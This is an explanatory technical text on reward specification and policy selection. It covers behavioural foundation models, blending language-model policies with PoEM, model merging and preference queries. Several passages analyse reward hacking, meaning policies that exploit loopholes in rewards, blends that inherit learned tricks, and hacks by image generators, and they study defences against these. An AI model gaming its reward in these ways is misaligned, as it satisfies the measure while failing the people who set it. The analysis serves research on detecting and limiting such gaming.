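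Chance can inflate a measured success rate without making the search choose badly, but it can also cause bad choices. If each policy is run 100 times, a blend with a true success rate of 0.65 will beat a parent with a true rate of 0.70 about one time in five.

### Testing the winner again

The remedy is to run the chosen blend on new trials and report only those results. Cao and colleagues do not mention doing this. All 18 success rates they report for blends on RoboTwin 2.0, and all four for the real robot, equal the highest value in the full search results in their appendix. New trials would be very unlikely to reproduce all of these numbers exactly.

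The better parent also needs new trials, because it too was chosen by a noisy comparison. With 100 new runs each and success rates near 0.7, the standard error of the difference is about 0.065, almost as large as the gain in question. With 400 each it falls to about 0.032, and a true gain of 0.07 would usually stand out. This adds 800 runs to the 1,100 in the search, which is feasible in a simulator but a lot of work on a real robot. The engineer also has to accept the result, because trying the runner-up after a disappointing retest would make the new trials part of the search and reintroduce the winner's curse.

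Reporting the best of several results is not unusual in robotics. Jiang and colleagues' own audit reports the best of several saved versions of its small test model. They also checked claims to have beaten the previous best result on a benchmark, using only the published averages. They could prove that the improvement was statistically significant for 73.7% of the claims on RoboTwin 2.0, but for only 19.8% on LIBERO, the most widely used of the five benchmarks they studied. When they drew new starting positions for LIBERO and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three published policies, success rates changed by less than one percentage point.

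## Behavioural foundation models: selecting a policy from reward samples

The engineers in the robot-arm search could only find out how well each blend worked by running it many times. Another approach records in advance what each policy tends to do, so a computer can score the policies on a new task without running them. The user still supplies a reward, or something equivalent to one, but no algorithm trains a policy on it. These systems therefore show which problems of reward specification remain without reward training for the new task.

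### Ranking policies by what they accumulate

André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind developed one such method. An engineer chooses some features φ(s), which are measurable quantities such as the gold that an agent picks up in state s or whether it touches lava there. A policy's successor features are the totals of these quantities that it can expect from a given point onwards:

ψ^π(s, a) = E(Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁)).

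Here the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. γ is a number slightly below one that makes later steps count less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), as in the commuter's choice of route, the policy's expected total reward is w·ψ.

Suppose policy A collects 5 gold and touches lava twice, while policy B collects 3 gold and never touches lava (ignoring γ). With w = (1, 0), which counts only gold, A wins 5 to 3. With w = (1, −2), which also subtracts two points for each touch of lava, B wins 3 to 1. A user who forgets to penalise lava therefore gets policy A. This is an ordinary reward error, even though nothing was trained on the faulty reward. The engineer can also make the mistake earlier, by leaving lava out of the features, and then no choice of w can penalise it.

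The agent can also switch between policies as it goes. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value of w·ψ under any policy in the library, a rule called generalised policy improvement. Suppose B has just picked up its third piece of gold, and from that spot A would collect two more without touching lava. With w = (1, −2), the agent follows B and then A, and finishes with 5 gold and no lava, which beats both policies. If the successor features are exact, the combined policy never scores worse than the best policy in the library. But this guarantee only covers the score under w, which may not match what the user wants. With w = (1, 0), for example, the agent would go through lava whenever that gained it more gold.

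DeepMind tested the rule on a small grid containing coffee and food, with one policy that sought coffee and another that sought food. The agent immediately behaved sensibly when asked to get coffee and avoid food, although it had never learned to avoid anything. Its library of policies still limits what it can do. In the commuting example, an agent that knew no route from the first café to the second would never visit both.

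### A policy for every vector

Choosing features by hand is hard for a humanoid body, whose state in one simulator takes 358 numbers to describe. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the features instead. Its system, Meta Motivo, is a behavioural foundation model, a model that trains without task rewards and can then return a policy for a reward supplied later. It contains a continuous family of policies π_z, where z is a list of 256 numbers. Choosing z is like choosing blend weights, except that it selects one policy from the family instead of mixing a few separate ones.

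The model learns two functions. B(s) summarises a state, and F(s, a, z) summarises where policy π_z is likely to go after taking action a in state s. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the policy will later visit s′, relative to how common that state is in the training data. Multiplying these visits by a reward and adding them up gives the policy's expected total reward. This simplifies to F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of B(s) times the reward. During training, each π_z learns to choose the actions that maximise F(s, a, z)·z, so it becomes approximately the best policy for any reward for which z_r = z.

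Users can choose z in three ways:

| Prompt | What the user supplies | Formula for z |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | States s₁, …, sₙ, each with a reward rᵢ | (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ B(sᵢ) |
| Goal | One state g, such as a pose | B(g) |
| Demonstration | The states s₁, …, sₙ of a recorded motion | (1/n) Σᵢ B(sᵢ) |

The three formulas are closely related because a goal acts like a reward for being in one state, and a demonstration acts like an equal reward for every state in the recording. Someone who supplies a pose doesn't write a reward formula, but the model still uses the pose as a reward. Researchers have also prompted such models with language.

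For their reward tests, Tirinzoni and colleagues labelled 100,000 stored states and gave much more weight to those with high rewards. To copy a long motion, they recalculated z at every step from the next few states of the recording.

Part of the specification is in the training data. A discriminator, similar to the one used to train game characters in different styles, rewarded the policies for visiting states like those in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people (8,902 recordings). Without this part of the training, the model got about a tenth of the best method's score on reward tasks and failed every goal and tracking task. It had learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing.

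### More reward, but less natural movement

The researchers compared Meta Motivo with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they trained from scratch for each of 45 rewards and 50 goal poses. For each task they kept TD3's best result from five training runs, which favours TD3. On average, Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as TD3. It reached 48% of the goal poses, compared with 98% for TD3. It also copied 83% of recorded motions that it had not trained on, compared with 94% for policies trained separately on each motion. A larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters, earned 72% as much reward as TD3 and reached 66% of the goal poses.

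Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Meta Motivo matched TD3 at standing with both hands low, but earned only a third as much reward as TD3 for holding both hands in a narrow band at medium height. It also did poorly on ground movements, which are unlike most of its motion data. But it was faster, taking about 12 seconds in total to label the states, choose z and run the policy, whereas TD3 needed a new training run for every task.

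Fifty people then watched pairs of clips, one from each system, without knowing which was which. They judged whether each clip achieved the task, described in words such as "standing with left hand low", and which movement, if either, looked more human. On the reward tasks, they gave the two systems similar success rates, even though TD3 had earned far more reward. They rated Meta Motivo as more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On the goal poses, the figures were 69% and 6%.

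Much of TD3's extra reward therefore made no difference to whether raters thought the task was done. The extra reward may still reflect real differences in quality that a yes-or-no question can miss, such as how steadily the humanoid holds a pose. But the rewards clearly left out something the raters could see.

Motion data can fill such gaps. The researchers wrote some deliberately vague rewards, including one for running that was 1 whenever the square of the horizontal speed exceeded 2 and 0 otherwise, with no terms for direction or posture. With Meta Motivo, the humanoid ran forwards naturally, probably because most of the people in the recordings ran forwards, while TD3 produced completely unnatural movements. Two other rewards were for standing with the right foot above a medium or a high threshold. Meta Motivo raised the foot to different heights for the two tasks, although the higher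 position would have satisfied both rewards.

This helps only if the user wants the humanoid to do what people in the recordings usually do. Someone who wanted it to run backwards would have to specify that, as with any other reward.

Users may also still have to balance conflicting rewards. Another test combined walking forwards with raising the arms. The reward for walking required movement, but the reward for raising the arms favoured stillness, so the test used a weighted average of the two, with weights that varied between combinations. Choosing these weights is ordinary reward engineering. Meta Motivo achieved 74% of TD3's reward on these nine tasks, and about 98% of the raters found its movements more natural.

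### What projection leaves out

A behavioural foundation model can represent a reward only as a weighted sum of its learned features. To choose a policy, these systems usually find the weights that come closest to the user's reward on a sample of states:

z_r = argmin_z E((r(s) − φ(s)·z)²).

This is an ordinary least-squares fit, which projects the reward onto the features. If the features can express the reward exactly and the training was perfect, the selected policy is optimal for that reward. If the features can't express it exactly, the projection loses part of the reward. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* that, in the extreme case, the reward has no overlap with the features, so its projection is zero and gives no basis for choosing a policy.

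A less extreme loss can be harder to notice. Suppose the only learned feature is gold, and a quarter of the sampled states with gold also contain lava. The user carefully specifies one point for gold and minus two for lava. A safe state with gold is worth 1, and one with lava is worth −1, so the average reward in states with gold is

(3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 4 = 0.5.

The least-squares fit gives half a point for gold, with or without lava. The lava penalty has only lowered the reward for gold, and halving a reward doesn't change which policy maximises it. The agent therefore behaves as though the user had never mentioned lava.

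Many of Meta Motivo's benchmark rewards include a penalty for forceful control actions, which engineers commonly add to prevent rapid, unnatural movements. Meta Motivo infers rewards only from states, so it can't represent this penalty. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that they rely entirely on the motion data to prevent such movements.

Least squares can also put states in the wrong order. Suppose a user wants a humanoid to walk with its arms raised and labels 100 states, and the model has one feature for walking and one for raised arms:

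| State | Number of samples | User's reward | Least-squares fit | Another fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, arms down | 89 | −0.1 | −0.09 | 0.2 |
| Standing, arms raised | 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Walking, arms raised | 1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.7 |

Least squares gives walking a weight of about −0.09 and raised arms a weight of 0.55. It fits the 89 common states very closely, but it ranks standing still with raised arms above the behaviour the user asked for. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 put all three states in the right order, although their total squared error is about 25 times as large. The original reward was correct here and the features could express the right order, so the error came from the method of choosing z.

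### Better choices of z, and what they cost

A user who can score the agent while it acts can start from the policy that the projection selects and improve it using the full reward. Sikchi and colleagues keep the pretrained networks fixed and adjust only z. One of their algorithms, LoLA, tries several nearby values of z from the same starting state and moves towards those that earn more reward. Within 20 episodes it increased the reward by about 10% in four simpler simulated environments and by about 40% on Meta Motivo's humanoid. The better policies were already in the family, but the projection had not selected them.

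LoLA has to return the agent to arbitrary earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a physical robot. The other algorithm, ReLA, doesn't need this. It trains a small network to estimate the value of the reward that the projection missed. ReLA's performance sometimes dropped before it improved.

The researchers also used three other behavioural foundation models to test whether the projection itself was at fault. They searched each model's family of policies twice, and searching with the full reward consistently found better policies than searching with its projected version. When the agent gathered new experience during the search, optimising the projected reward sometimes made performance worse, perhaps because the projection was less accurate in states outside the original data.

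Reward labels can be expensive, especially if a person has to judge each state from an image. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, reduce the number needed by choosing where to collect them. Their method, OpTI-BFM, begins with no labels and keeps a set C of the reward weights that are still plausible. At each step it chooses

z = argmax_z max_{w in C} w·ψ(s, z),

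which is the policy that promises the most reward under the most favourable weights in the set. The agent acts, receives a reward label for the state and narrows the set. If the promise was too optimistic, the new labels will usually show it.

On three simulated robots with four tasks each, OpTI-BFM needed five episodes (5,000 steps) to match a policy chosen from 50,000 labelled states. A variant that gives less weight to old labels could also follow a target speed that changed during the run, which might suit a user who changes their mind. A formula supplied the labels in these tests. A person taking two seconds per label would need nearly three hours to provide 5,000, which is still a lot of work for one new behaviour.

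Rupf and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over n episodes, compared with always using the best z, grows no faster than roughly d√n, where d is the number of features. So the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the features can express the reward, apart from random noise. If they can't, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n, and more labels no longer guarantee that the average loss disappears. For example, an agent whose features omit lava could fail to learn to represent the penalty, however many labels it collects.

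Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, need no new interaction. Their method, BLS, addresses the ordering problem directly. They prove that the reward lost by optimising a reconstructed reward r̂ instead of the true reward r is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖_∞,

where ΔM measures how differently the two optimal policies visit states and Δr is the error in the reconstructed reward. A wrong reward does no harm if it leads to the same visits. Least squares tries to reduce the reward error but ignores the visits.

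The states the best policy visits are unknown, so BLS uses the order of the rewards as a rough guide. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward group, typically the top 5%, and a low-reward group. It then adjusts z to widen the gap between the groups in the reconstructed reward, without moving too far from the original fit. Tu and colleagues describe the link between reward order and visits as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

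BLS improved on least squares in 42 of the 45 humanoid reward tasks. It also improved on the weighted method that Meta Motivo originally used. Across five published versions of Meta Motivo, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.70, where 1 is the score of the expert policies. The calculation took about 1.4 seconds.

Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with ReLA and LoLA on nine navigation and manipulation tasks with rare rewards. Averaged over five kinds of learned features, least squares succeeded 28.7% of the time and BLS 35.1%. After 20 episodes of interaction, LoLA succeeded 27.7% of the time and ReLA 20.8%. The extra interaction did not help, perhaps because an agent that seldom reaches the goal receives little useful feedback.

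Adding features doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In one maze, going from 50 to 500 features with the same number of labels cut the success rate of least squares from 74% to 9%. The success rate of BLS stayed near or above 80%.

The methods ask for different things from the user:

| Method | Reward labels | New interaction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Motivo's original method (Tirinzoni and colleagues) | 100,000 stored states | None | 61% of TD3's reward |
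| LoLA (Sikchi and colleagues) | Labelled states for the starting policy, then a reward at each step | 20 episodes | About 40% more reward on the humanoid |
| OpTI-BFM (Rupf and colleagues) | About 5,000, one per step | 5 episodes | Matched selection from 50,000 labels on simpler robots |
| BLS (Tu and colleagues) | 10,000 stored states, or 50,000 for the humanoid | None | Humanoid score up from 0.61 to 0.70 |

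Labelling many states takes little human effort if the user can write the reward as a formula, because a computer can then label 100,000 states in seconds. The difficult part is getting the formula right. Behavioural foundation models may help with this too, because a user who sees the resulting behaviour within 12 seconds can correct a bad formula much sooner than one who has to wait for a training run.

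### Does projection also filter out gaming?

Projection might discard the parts of a reward that a stronger optimiser would exploit. The human ratings seem to support this, since Meta Motivo earned less reward than TD3 but moved more naturally and seemed to complete the tasks about as often.

However, the two systems differ in several ways. TD3 optimised the full reward and could produce any movement that the simulated body allowed. Meta Motivo used a projected reward, chose from a limited family of policies and had learned from recordings of people. The version without motion data also used a projected reward but could barely stand. Tirinzoni and colleagues credit the motion data, not the projection, with making up for vague rewards. Unnatural movement is also an imperfect sign of gaming, because a strange posture may still serve the user's purpose.

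A better test would select two policies from the same family, one with the projected reward and one by searching with the full reward, and ask people to rate both. Sikchi and colleagues produced both kinds of policy, but they measured the improvement by the reward itself. Their 40% gain on the humanoid shows that the original choice of z missed available reward, but not whether people would have preferred the new behaviour.

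Projection keeps whatever part of the reward the features can express, whether or not the user wants it, so there is little reason to expect it to remove loopholes in particular. In the Lego example, features that track the height of the red block's bottom face would preserve the flawed reward exactly, and the model could select a policy that flips the block if the family included one. But features that don't represent lava or forceful actions would remove a penalty on them that the user had deliberately included.

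A limited family of policies gives more dependable protection, because the model cannot select a movement that no z produces. The same limit also excludes behaviour that users might want, and Meta Motivo never reached either of the two handstand poses among its goals. Adapting z to the full reward keeps this limit but restores everything the projection removed, which could include a loophole as well as a penalty.

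## Language models: fitting blend weights to a target score

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its observation and the response as its action. Developers can train copies of one model on different rewards, such as correctness, brevity or safety, and then blend the copies. *PoEM*, a September 2026 paper by Kimia Hamidieh, Giannis Daras and Antonio Torralba, fits the blend weights to a new target reward, much as a behavioural foundation model fits a reward to its learned features. The method relies on a proof that, under idealised conditions, the blend weights are also the weights of a reward function.

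### Choosing the weights is choosing a reward

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, the common starting model. For a reward r, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt and y is a response. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β is the penalty coefficient. If training can reach any policy at all, the best one is

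π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward simply scales each response's original probability up or down.

Now suppose that each library policy πₖ is the optimum for its own reward rₖ, with the same reference model and the same β. The blend multiplies the changes that training made to the reference model:

π_a(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) Πₖ (πₖ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^aₖ.

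When the blend weights aₖ add up to one, the reference model cancels out and this is the ordinary product rule. Each ratio in the product is proportional to exp(rₖ/β), so the whole product is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp(Σₖ aₖ rₖ(x, y) / β).

This is the optimum for the reward Σₖ aₖ rₖ, so choosing the blend weights is the same as choosing how much each reward counts.

A prompt with only two possible responses, one detailed and one brief, shows this in numbers. Let β be 1 and the blend weights be 1 and 0.5:

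| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Policy 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Blend | 0.634 | 0.366 |

The weights add up to 1.5, so the reference model gets an exponent of −0.5. The product is 0.5^−0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25^0.5 ≈ 0.530 for the detailed response and 0.5^−0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75^0.5 ≈ 0.306 for the brief one. Rescaling gives 0.634 and 0.366.

The rewards give the same answer. Policy 1 makes the detailed response three times as likely as the brief one, so its reward must be higher for the detailed response by ln 3, or about 1.10. Policy 2's reward is higher for the brief response by the same amount. In the weighted sum, the detailed response has a reward of 1.10 and the brief one 0.55. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(1.10) and exp(0.55) gives 1.5 and 0.866, which rescale to 0.634 and 0.366.

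Here, changing a policy's weight also changes the weight on its reward, whereas turning up "quiet" on the table-clearing robot did not specify a reward. *PoEM* shows that even if the library policies are badly trained and none is optimal for the reward its designers wrote, their product is still the exact optimum for an implicit reward, β Σₖ aₖ ln(πₖ/π_ref). Anyone who sets the weights has therefore picked a reward function, whether they fitted the weights, guessed them or adjusted them while reading the responses.

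Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* to argue against adding rewards together before training. They point out that rewards have different scales and that conflicting goals compete within each training update. Their system trains one policy per reward, plus a negative policy that learns to fail on any of them. The blend divides by the negative policy's probabilities, and the user can set the weights when running the model. On scientific questions, the system's overall score for accuracy and formatting was 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points higher on three small models than that of the best method that combined rewards.

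The derivation starts by maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failures, so mixing the policies is another way of mixing the rewards. It seems to improve training, and it lets the user choose the weights later, but the user still has to choose them.

### Where practice departs from the proof

Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum, and some have no penalty for leaving the reference model. Differences in the penalty between policies also distort the weights. Halving the penalty coefficient β doubles the logarithm of each probability ratio, so a policy trained with half the penalty has twice the effect on the blend at the same weight.

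Some common training methods discard the scale of the reward. One divides each reward by its spread across responses to the same prompt, and another uses only which of two responses scored higher. With these methods, a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. A blend of library policies moves less, because their changes partly cancel out. *PoEM* compensates by multiplying the combined change by a strength factor. For two equally weighted policies whose changes are uncorrelated and equally large, the factor is √2.

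Language models also produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proof requires multiplying the probabilities of whole responses, and multiplying probabilities at every token is not quite the same. When the researchers checked the difference on three targets by reweighting sampled responses, the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations, so this approximation does not seem to be the main source of error.

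### Fitting the weights to scored responses

A user who has a target reward usually won't know how to write it as a sum of the library's rewards. The researchers therefore collect a calibration set, which contains several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and score every response with the target reward. For each library policy they also calculate φₖ = ln(πₖ/π_ref), which is positive if training made the response more likely. They then choose the weights that best predict the scores:

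â = argmin_a Σ (r̃ − β Σₖ aₖ φ̃ₖ)² + λ Σₖ aₖ².

The tildes mean that the average for each prompt has been subtracted, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the best policy. The last term discourages extreme weights. If the rewards behind the library policies are available, they can replace the φₖ.

They test the fit on prompts left out of the regression, and call the result coverage:

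coverage = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared centred scores),

with both quantities summed over the held-out responses. If the centred scores have a total square of 10 and the errors a total of 7, coverage is 0.3. Low coverage is a warning that the library may not contain the behaviour that the target rewards, and the researchers suggest training another policy in that case.

About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts. That is only about 400 scores, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for every response it generates. The researchers suggest that this could make expensive scores, such as those from human raters, affordable, though they tested only scores that a computer could calculate. A person who can grade 400 responses might then get a blend without writing a scoring formula.

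The search for robot arms ran many blends and kept the most successful, whereas the regression here is meant to predict the policy that training on the target reward would produce. If that training would produce a policy that exploits a loophole in the reward, a perfectly predicted policy would exploit it too.

### How closely the blends match real training

The researchers trained a model on each target reward and compared it with the blend. Most experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For mathematics, one library policy learned to give correct answers and the other learned to keep responses short. The targets combined these two rewards in three different proportions. The blend's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. This experiment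 used the known reward weights, so it tested whether blending is equivalent to training on the target reward, but not whether the blend weights can be fitted to a score.

A blend can also be measured by the share of the training gain it recovers, where the reference model scores 0% and the trained model 100%. On combinations of learned reward models, blends recovered 78% to 108%. On combinations of 20 rewards with simple formulas, such as vocabulary diversity or readability, they recovered 83% to 100% after the strength correction. These ranges cover typical results for different groups of targets, not the best and worst individual blends.

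A blend can match the target score without behaving like the trained model. When the library policies had been trained on fixed pairs of responses, the blends earned about the target reward, but only 13 of 32 were closer to the trained model than the reference model was. When the policies had been trained with the same kinds of reward on new responses they generated themselves, all 32 blends were closer.

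For a harder test, the researchers removed one policy at a time from the library and tried to predict it from the remaining policies, using only scores from the removed policy's reward. They classed a reward as covered if its coverage was above 0.3. In the library based on learned reward models, every value was below 0.3, so they used the median as the cutoff.

| Library | Median gain recovered, covered | Median gain recovered, not covered |
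|---|---|---|
| 20 formula rewards, learning from new responses | 55% | 22% |
| The same 20 rewards, learning from fixed pairs | 69% | 29% |
| 10 learned reward models | 60% | 43% |

Three of the 23 covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. The standard was lenient: a prediction failed only if it recovered less than half the gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. Coverage seems useful for ranking targets within one library, but no single threshold works for every library. With another library of four reward models, coverage was close to zero, yet the blends recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. Increasing the strength factor did not fix the blends for uncovered targets, and sometimes moved them further from the trained model.

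A blend can imitate training on a reward that is not a sum of the library's rewards, partly because different rewards push a model in similar directions. In the library of ten reward models, nine of the rewards typically explained 50% of the variation in the tenth. The nine corresponding policies explained 88% of the variation in how the tenth policy had changed.

Blending worked well, however, only when designers had already trained policies on very similar rewards. To imitate training on a large reward model, the researchers blended five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family. The blend recovered the whole gain from that training, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained model than a second training run was. A blend of nine policies based on other groups' reward models recovered only 60% of the gain, while drawing 16 responses from the reference model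 and keeping the highest-scoring one recovered 70%.

### What a good fit can miss

Coverage is an average over the calibration responses, so it is weak evidence about behaviour they do not include. *PoEM* warns that training may exploit a rare response outside the calibration set, and that the prediction could then fail despite high coverage.

Suppose a blend produces a trick in one response out of 1,000, and the target reward scores those responses 10 points higher than the blend's implicit reward does. Otherwise the two rewards agree, and β is 1. The optimal policy for the target multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the trick appears in about 96% of its responses. But a calibration set of 400 responses from the blend has a 67% chance of not containing the trick, in which case coverage would be perfect.

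How serious this is depends on how the developer uses the blend. A developer who uses the blend itself has avoided the trick, but one who uses it as a quick preview of what a candidate reward would do in a long training run gets false reassurance. The researchers consider such previews most useful for finding effects that the reward does not measure, but they have not tested whether their method predicts those effects.

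Even a large calibration set can't make up for information that the library's rewards leave out. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, study a related problem, in which a developer has several cheap proxies and a small number of true scores. Their method fits a function g of the proxies R to the true reward R*, then uses g(R) to steer a generative model. They prove that

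E((g(R) − R*)²) = v + E((g(R) − μ)²),

where μ is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the proxies. The constant v is the average variation in the true reward that remains when all the proxies are known. More true scores can bring g closer to μ, but only better proxies can reduce v.

They also show that one output can beat another on every proxy and still be worse on the true reward. For example, an answer may be more fluent and more detailed but cite a source that doesn't exist. If the library has one policy for fluency and one for detail, every blend with positive weights favours the worse answer. A negative weight could reverse the ranking, but it would also penalise fluency or detail in honest answers. Sargood and colleagues allow more flexible functions than a weighted sum for this reason, although no function of the proxies can recover information that none of them contains.

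### Evolutionary merging

Model merging combines the parameters of several language models into a single network, which avoids the large amount of compute needed to run them all at once. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), the most important condition for merging is that the models were trained from the same starting model. Networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their parameters mixes unrelated features. Models with a common starting point tend to stay close enough that averaging does little damage.

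Averaging parameters is not the same as multiplying probabilities, so merge weights can't be converted exactly into reward weights. Developers can instead search for merge weights by trial and error. An evolutionary search starts with merged models that have different weights and evaluates each one on the search criterion, usually a benchmark score. It then combines and randomly alters the weights of the best models to produce the next generation.

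Testing every candidate on a whole benchmark takes a lot of computing. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an earlier search with 1,000 trials would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. Its method tests each candidate on as few as 20 questions and estimates the candidate's score on the rest.

The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method that also has a long history in school and university tests. The probability that model m answers question i correctly is

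pᵢₘ = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + δᵢ)),

where γₘ lists the model's abilities, αᵢ says which abilities the question needs and δᵢ is its difficulty. The researchers estimate the questions' properties from public test results, and the parent models' abilities from their answers to the full benchmark. They assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. They then only have to estimate the few weights in that sum from the 20 answers.

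Suppose a merged model answers 12 of the 20 test questions correctly on a 1,000-question benchmark, and the formula predicts 55% accuracy on the other 980. Its estimated score is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.551. Across five benchmarks, this estimate had a smaller error than either the raw score on the same questions or a standard version of item response theory. The whole search used about one-fiftieth as much computing as the earlier method.

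Mencattini and colleagues merged a mathematics model with models for different languages and tested the merged models on translated school mathematics problems. The merged models were 10% to 20% more accurate than their parents. In Japanese, the merged model was less accurate than one found by the earlier search, which used the full dataset. They also merged models for four languages, and the combined model was more accurate on science questions than each parent in that parent's own language. The largest gain was in Dutch, where accuracy rose from 50% to 69%.

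### The benchmark as a specification

For the mathematics problems, the search counted an answer as correct if its last number was right and a language detector recognised the required language. The second condition is there because somebody anticipated that a model could otherwise earn full marks by answering in English. The criterion doesn't check the reasoning before the last number, so the search could favour a model that explains its answers badly.

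Small test sets also make the winner's curse worse. If 25 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 20 questions with independent errors, the best one will appear to score about 72%. Item response theory should reduce this inflation by making the estimates less noisy, but it can't remove it. One of the paper's theorems doesn't account for this inflation. It states that if each model's estimate is off by at most ε on average, the best estimated score is also within ε of the best true score on average. In this example, each candidate's average error is about 9 percentage points, but the winner's score is about 22 points too high.

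Mencattini and colleagues avoid reporting inflated scores by taking the search questions from the benchmark's test set and measuring final accuracy on the remaining questions. Their main results give only this final accuracy, so they don't show how far it fell below the score that won the search. The two sets of questions are also not fully separate, because the researchers estimated the parents' abilities from the parents' answers to all the questions. And since both sets come from the same benchmark, high final accuracy doesn't show that the model will do well on other kinds of mathematics.

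Merging an Italian model with itself, as a check against overfitting, produced no improvement. This is weak evidence against overfitting, because merging a model with itself produces little variation to search over. Merging two different Italian models with similar mathematical ability would have been a better test.

### Whether blends inherit hacks

A library policy may already have learned to game its own reward. The regression in *PoEM* uses what each policy learned, so if a policy trained for formality also learned to game its formality reward, giving it any weight adds some of that behavior to the blend.

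How much of the trick survives depends on whether the other policies share it. Suppose the reference model uses a trick in 0.1% of its responses, and a library policy that has learned it does so in 50%. A product blend of two equally weighted policies would use the trick this often:

| | No strength correction | Strength factor of 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy has learned the trick | 3% | 12% |
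| Both have learned it | 50% | 95% |

If only one policy has learned a trick, the blend uses it less often than that policy does, but still much more often than the reference model. If both have learned it, blending gives no protection, and the strength correction can even make the trick more common than in either policy. The correction makes up for changes that cancel out, but it also amplifies changes that the policies share.

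One precaution is to inspect the library first. For its library of ten learned reward models, *PoEM* dropped any policy if half or more of its responses shared a surface feature, such as emoji. This removes obvious hacks, but somebody has to decide which features look suspicious.

An experiment with image generators comes closer to a direct test. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev with both a reward learned from about five million human votes and checklists of what each prompt asked for. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring hacks. It added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

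They then trained a second version with detectors for both hacks. A detected hack cancelled any positive reward from the preference model, but avoiding one earned nothing extra. This was meant to stop the model from learning to satisfy the detectors, and it worked much better than adding a reward for passing them. They then averaged the parameter changes from the two runs with equal weights.

A language-model judge, itself a proxy, compared each version with the original model on 1,000 prompts. The run without detectors won 64.2% of the comparisons, the run with detectors won 63.5%, and the average of the two models won 66.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. With a different preference model in the reward, the figures were 58.1%, 57.1% and 62.6%. In both cases, averaging two saved versions of the same run helped less, which suggests that the benefit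 came from combining different rewards.

The runs also often failed on different prompts. The run without detectors clearly lost on 204 prompts and the run with detectors on 234, with 92 in common. The averaged model had a win rate of 56% on prompts where only the run without detectors had lost, 40% where only the run with detectors had lost, and 30% where both had. Averaging therefore fixed some of each run's failures.

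These figures cover every kind of loss, not just the two hacks, and some of the recovery would probably have happened by chance with any new set of images. Ban and colleagues do not report how often the averaged model produced garbled text or unwanted photorealism. Their results are consistent with dilution, but testing it directly would require running both detectors on all three models and comparing the rates.

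Averaging the two models needed no search and no new reward, but one of them existed only because people had looked through the failures, recognised the hacks and written detectors for them.

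## Asking people which behaviour they prefer

People can also judge behaviour during the search, instead of inspecting the failures afterwards. In a preference query, the program shows a person two behaviours and records which one they prefer. It then discards the candidates that don't fit the answers so far, and repeats. The person doesn't write a formula or give a score, so the method suits users who only recognise what they want when they see it.

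### What the answers add up to

Most of these systems interpret the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a utility U, and that the person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A))).

If two behaviours have equal utilities, each is chosen with probability one half. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely.

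Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot watches many pairs of clips. She prefers the quiet policy to the fast one 75% of the time and to the careful one 60% of the time. Quiet's utility is therefore ln 3, or 1.10, above fast's and ln 1.5, or 0.41, above careful's. If fast has a utility of 0, careful has 0.69 and quiet has 1.10. The model then predicts that she would prefer careful to fast two times in three, even though she never compared those two.

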